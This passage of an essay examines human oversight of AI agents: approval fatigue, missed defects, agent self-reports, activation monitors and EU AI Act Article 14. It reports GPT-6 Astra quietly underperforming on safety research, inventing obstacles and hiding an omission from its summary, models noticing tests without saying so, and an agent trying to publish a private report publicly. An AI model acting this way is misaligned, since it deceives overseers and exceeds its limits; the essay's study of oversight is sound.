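Adding a person to the check would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5 per cent) that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Both probably missed some commands because they looked harmless, which made people less useful as a second safeguard.

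Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Mackworth's observers also missed more as time went on, but they had nothing to do between signals. The testers had to respond to every prompt, and the right response was nearly always the same, so habit may have mattered as much as tiredness. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The automatic check performed equally well however long the session lasted.

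The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let its agents run without interruption.

More importantly, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053 and been useless, so judging the automatic check properly also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless commands. The nearest figure Anthropic gives is for one customer, where about 10 per cent of sessions included at least one block, which suggests that the check does not interrupt people constantly. Even so, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large for these limits to explain easily. In *Auto mode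 is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but points out that the check still let 11 per cent of the commands through.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. Plans come up less often and concern something the user cares about, so people probably read them more closely. But they may reject a plan only because they would prefer another design, and plans may deserve rejection much more often than commands do. The figures therefore show that people engage with plans, but not how well they find faults in them.

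Many users also turn the prompts off. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If users disable a prompt because it annoys them, it gives no protection, like an alarm that a control-room crew has learned to silence.

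### Defects that pass the visible checks

Someone who reviews finished work has more time and fewer interruptions, but may still not know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect that passed the study's built-in checks in two, and contained an obvious defect that failed them in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

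One task was to add up what each member of a gym-like club owed, using a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect made the code ignore refunds, as if they were cancellations. For a member who had paid £40 and received a £40 refund, the code gave a total of £40 instead of zero. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge revealed this. The programmer had to think of testing a refund or notice the mistake in the code.

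Participants resolved 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
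| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved it | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a risk specific to the task, which suggests a poor understanding of how the code could go wrong more than a lack of activity. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Familiarity with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the defects they resolved as on those they did not (10.8 minutes against 5.8), partly because repairs take time.

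A failed check acted as a warning light. In the billing task with an obvious defect, the code returned nothing, the check failed, and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily identified such defects. Their success is not directly comparable with the 39 per cent, because they could not hand in the work until the check passed, and because the obvious defects were cruder and would have been easier to spot even without a check. The comparison still suggests that people respond when a signal shows them where to look. When the check passed, they often behaved as if it ruled out every fault, including those it was not designed to detect.

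The signal's effect on later work seems to have been brief. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a failed check, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because only six people contributed to it, but it agrees with the laboratory finding that people monitor a machine less closely when it seems reliable.

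The success rate also varied widely by defect, from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in the billing task. Real projects are much larger, which makes defects harder to find, but they also have higher stakes and often a second reviewer. The 39 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many defects programmers miss at work. The finding that confident people had often missed the defect is more useful, because a company may take a reviewer's confidence as a sign of a thorough review.

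### The agent's own report

Users who don't have time to inspect an agent's work often read its report instead. This is like relying on the lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed that the valve had been ordered to close but not whether it had closed. The report shows what the agent recorded as done. The user has to look at the changed files to see what the agent did, and check what those files now do to see whether it worked.

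In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart visible in the browser contained only two.

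An agent's report on its work is a weak indicator partly because the same model produces both. If the model misread the request, its report will probably repeat the mistake and look consistent with the work. Asking the agent to check its own work can catch simple slips but has a similar weakness. The tank gauge that only counted the pump's running time misled its operator in the same way.

The report can also leave out something that appears in the model's working. OpenAI described such cases in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), after its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety research or reported obstacles that did not exist. The AI commentator thezvi wrote in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do less, and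 that OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks that had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version in each pair looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on both.

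A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, says the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the cases in which Astra openly refused. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. In one example from the report, a researcher asked for data that included the reasoning of a grading model. Astra left that part out and decided, in its written reasoning, not to mention the omission in the summary.

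OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful increased the drop in performance by half, which fits that explanation. The behaviour was also rare in everyday use. In OpenAI's internal records, the model explicitly decided in its reasoning to give less help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety tasks and 0.11 per cent of ordinary capability research. These figures exclude any cases where the decision did not appear in the reasoning.

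The motive makes little difference to someone relying on the report. Research often stalls for good reasons, so a researcher would not be surprised to read that a permission is missing. IT之家 reports that one OpenAI researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model. OpenAI could measure the shortfall because it had built matching tasks to compare, which ordinary users don't have. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

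### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor that does not depend on the agent's words would be a more independent check. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's researchers have turned towards building one. Companies have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but this may catch less as newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models.

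The alternative is to inspect activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate these numbers, which are meaningless to a human reader, into ordinary language. The method uses two copies of the model. One describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

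Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model had detected that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. A report can omit this kind of information. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings by other methods.

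Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, an alert can give people a reason to investigate, but somebody still has to decide what it means. If alerts are frequent and mostly false, that person will face the same difficulty as a control-room operator.

### Replacing routine approval

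Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by no longer asking users to approve most actions. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans. If auto mode's automatic check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The check should never allow certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the organisation.

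The argument for this arrangement is strong. An automated check can examine the thousandth command as carefully as the first, while people miss most dangerous commands and soon miss more. Removing routine prompts leaves users with fewer decisions, on matters such as plans, which they seem to pay attention to. It also removes their main reason for turning off protection altogether. The check can look up facts that a hurried user would not, such as whether a destination is public. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to a private drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

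Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

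A better check does not guarantee fewer accidents if it leads people to use agents more. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116, so the ratio was

910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8

If agents in auto mode ran longer and did more, and so attempted about eight times as many dangerous actions, the same number would get through as before. Anthropic presents longer unattended work as a benefit of auto mode. An eightfold increase may be unlikely for one user but is quite possible for a company that starts running agents overnight.

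The arrangement also leaves the person with the rare, difficult cases, much as Bainbridge warned. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. A user who stopped following the agent's work hours ago may find this hard. Willison prefers to deny the agent access to data or tools with which it could do serious harm. This safeguard doesn't depend on a person noticing a problem, but an agent without access to the billing system can't repair it.

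### Redesigning agents around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude instead from the same fatigue that if people cannot supervise today's agents, developers should build agents that people can supervise, and treat this as no less important than making agents more capable. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release will miss some failures. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it is in use, and today's products leave that job to a user who also wants the task finished.

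Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage accumulates. Like Bainbridge, they expect people who delegate work to lose the skills they need to judge it. Developers may also treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, simple summaries, which make careful checking even less likely. This loop could arise without anyone intending it, but they do not show that it has happened.

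Their remedies cover both the software and the workplace:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it does not influence them too early.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together, instead of asking about each one.
- Automatic checks deal with matters that need no judgement.
- Employers plant known errors in an agent's output to find out whether reviewers catch them, and give people breaks or retraining if they don't.
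- Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take turns at supervising, and have no personal stake in approving the result.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions already under way. Another is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They accept that these help but argue that explanations can be wrong and that no display can cure exhaustion after hours of approvals. A third is that better-trained models will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that nobody has built such models yet, and that training on users' preferences may reward smooth answers over correct ones.

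These replies are good reasons not to rely on a single remedy, but they do not show that the proposed remedies work. The paper mostly combines research on other kinds of automation. It also acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that employers could misuse records of how carefully people review. Planted errors are the easiest remedy to defend, because Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large trial of them and gave a clear measurement. A company could use the same method to test whether its own reviewers were protecting it.

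Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's interface to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could have missed a modest benefit. But a display that raises confidence without improving detection would make the overseer a worse safeguard, because others may rely on that confidence.

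The two responses overlap more than their supporters suggest. Both use machines for simple checks and reserve human attention for fewer decisions. They differ mainly over whether that is enough to keep the person capable of making those decisions. For routine commands, the evidence favours the automatic check. The case for automatic checks is weaker for finished work, because a test covers only what somebody thought to include. In the billing task, someone who knew what a refund should do could find a fault that the tests had missed. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to preserve that knowledge.

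### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also relies on human supervisors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. A programming agent usually isn't in this category, but an agent that rejects job applications could be.

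Under the EU AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and remain alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse what the system does. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

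The main criticism is that the law requires an overseer without ensuring that the overseer can succeed. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that such rules assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply the title term to descriptions that make a system sound safe by mentioning a "human in the loop" without showing that this person improves anything. They cite Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. The reviewer could then become a moral crumple zone, as the test driver in Tempe arguably did.

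Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance on tasks where the AI was better than the person and improve it on the others. On that evidence, a reviewer may contribute less as agents improve. But the average may not hold for a particular task, and a slightly less accurate combination may still be worth having if the person catches the most harmful errors.

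The criticism is partly unfair to Article 14, which requires effective oversight and places duties on the designer as well as the user. A reviewer with the authority and time to reverse a decision can also give applicants someone to appeal to, even if the reviewer is poor at spotting errors unprompted. Article 14 is weaker on how anyone would establish that oversight is effective, because it sets no detection rate. When a company tests a nuclear control room, American regulators ask for realistic failures and representative operators. Unless regulators require similar tests for AI oversight, a company could appoint a trained reviewer with a working stop button who still approves about six in seven dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did.
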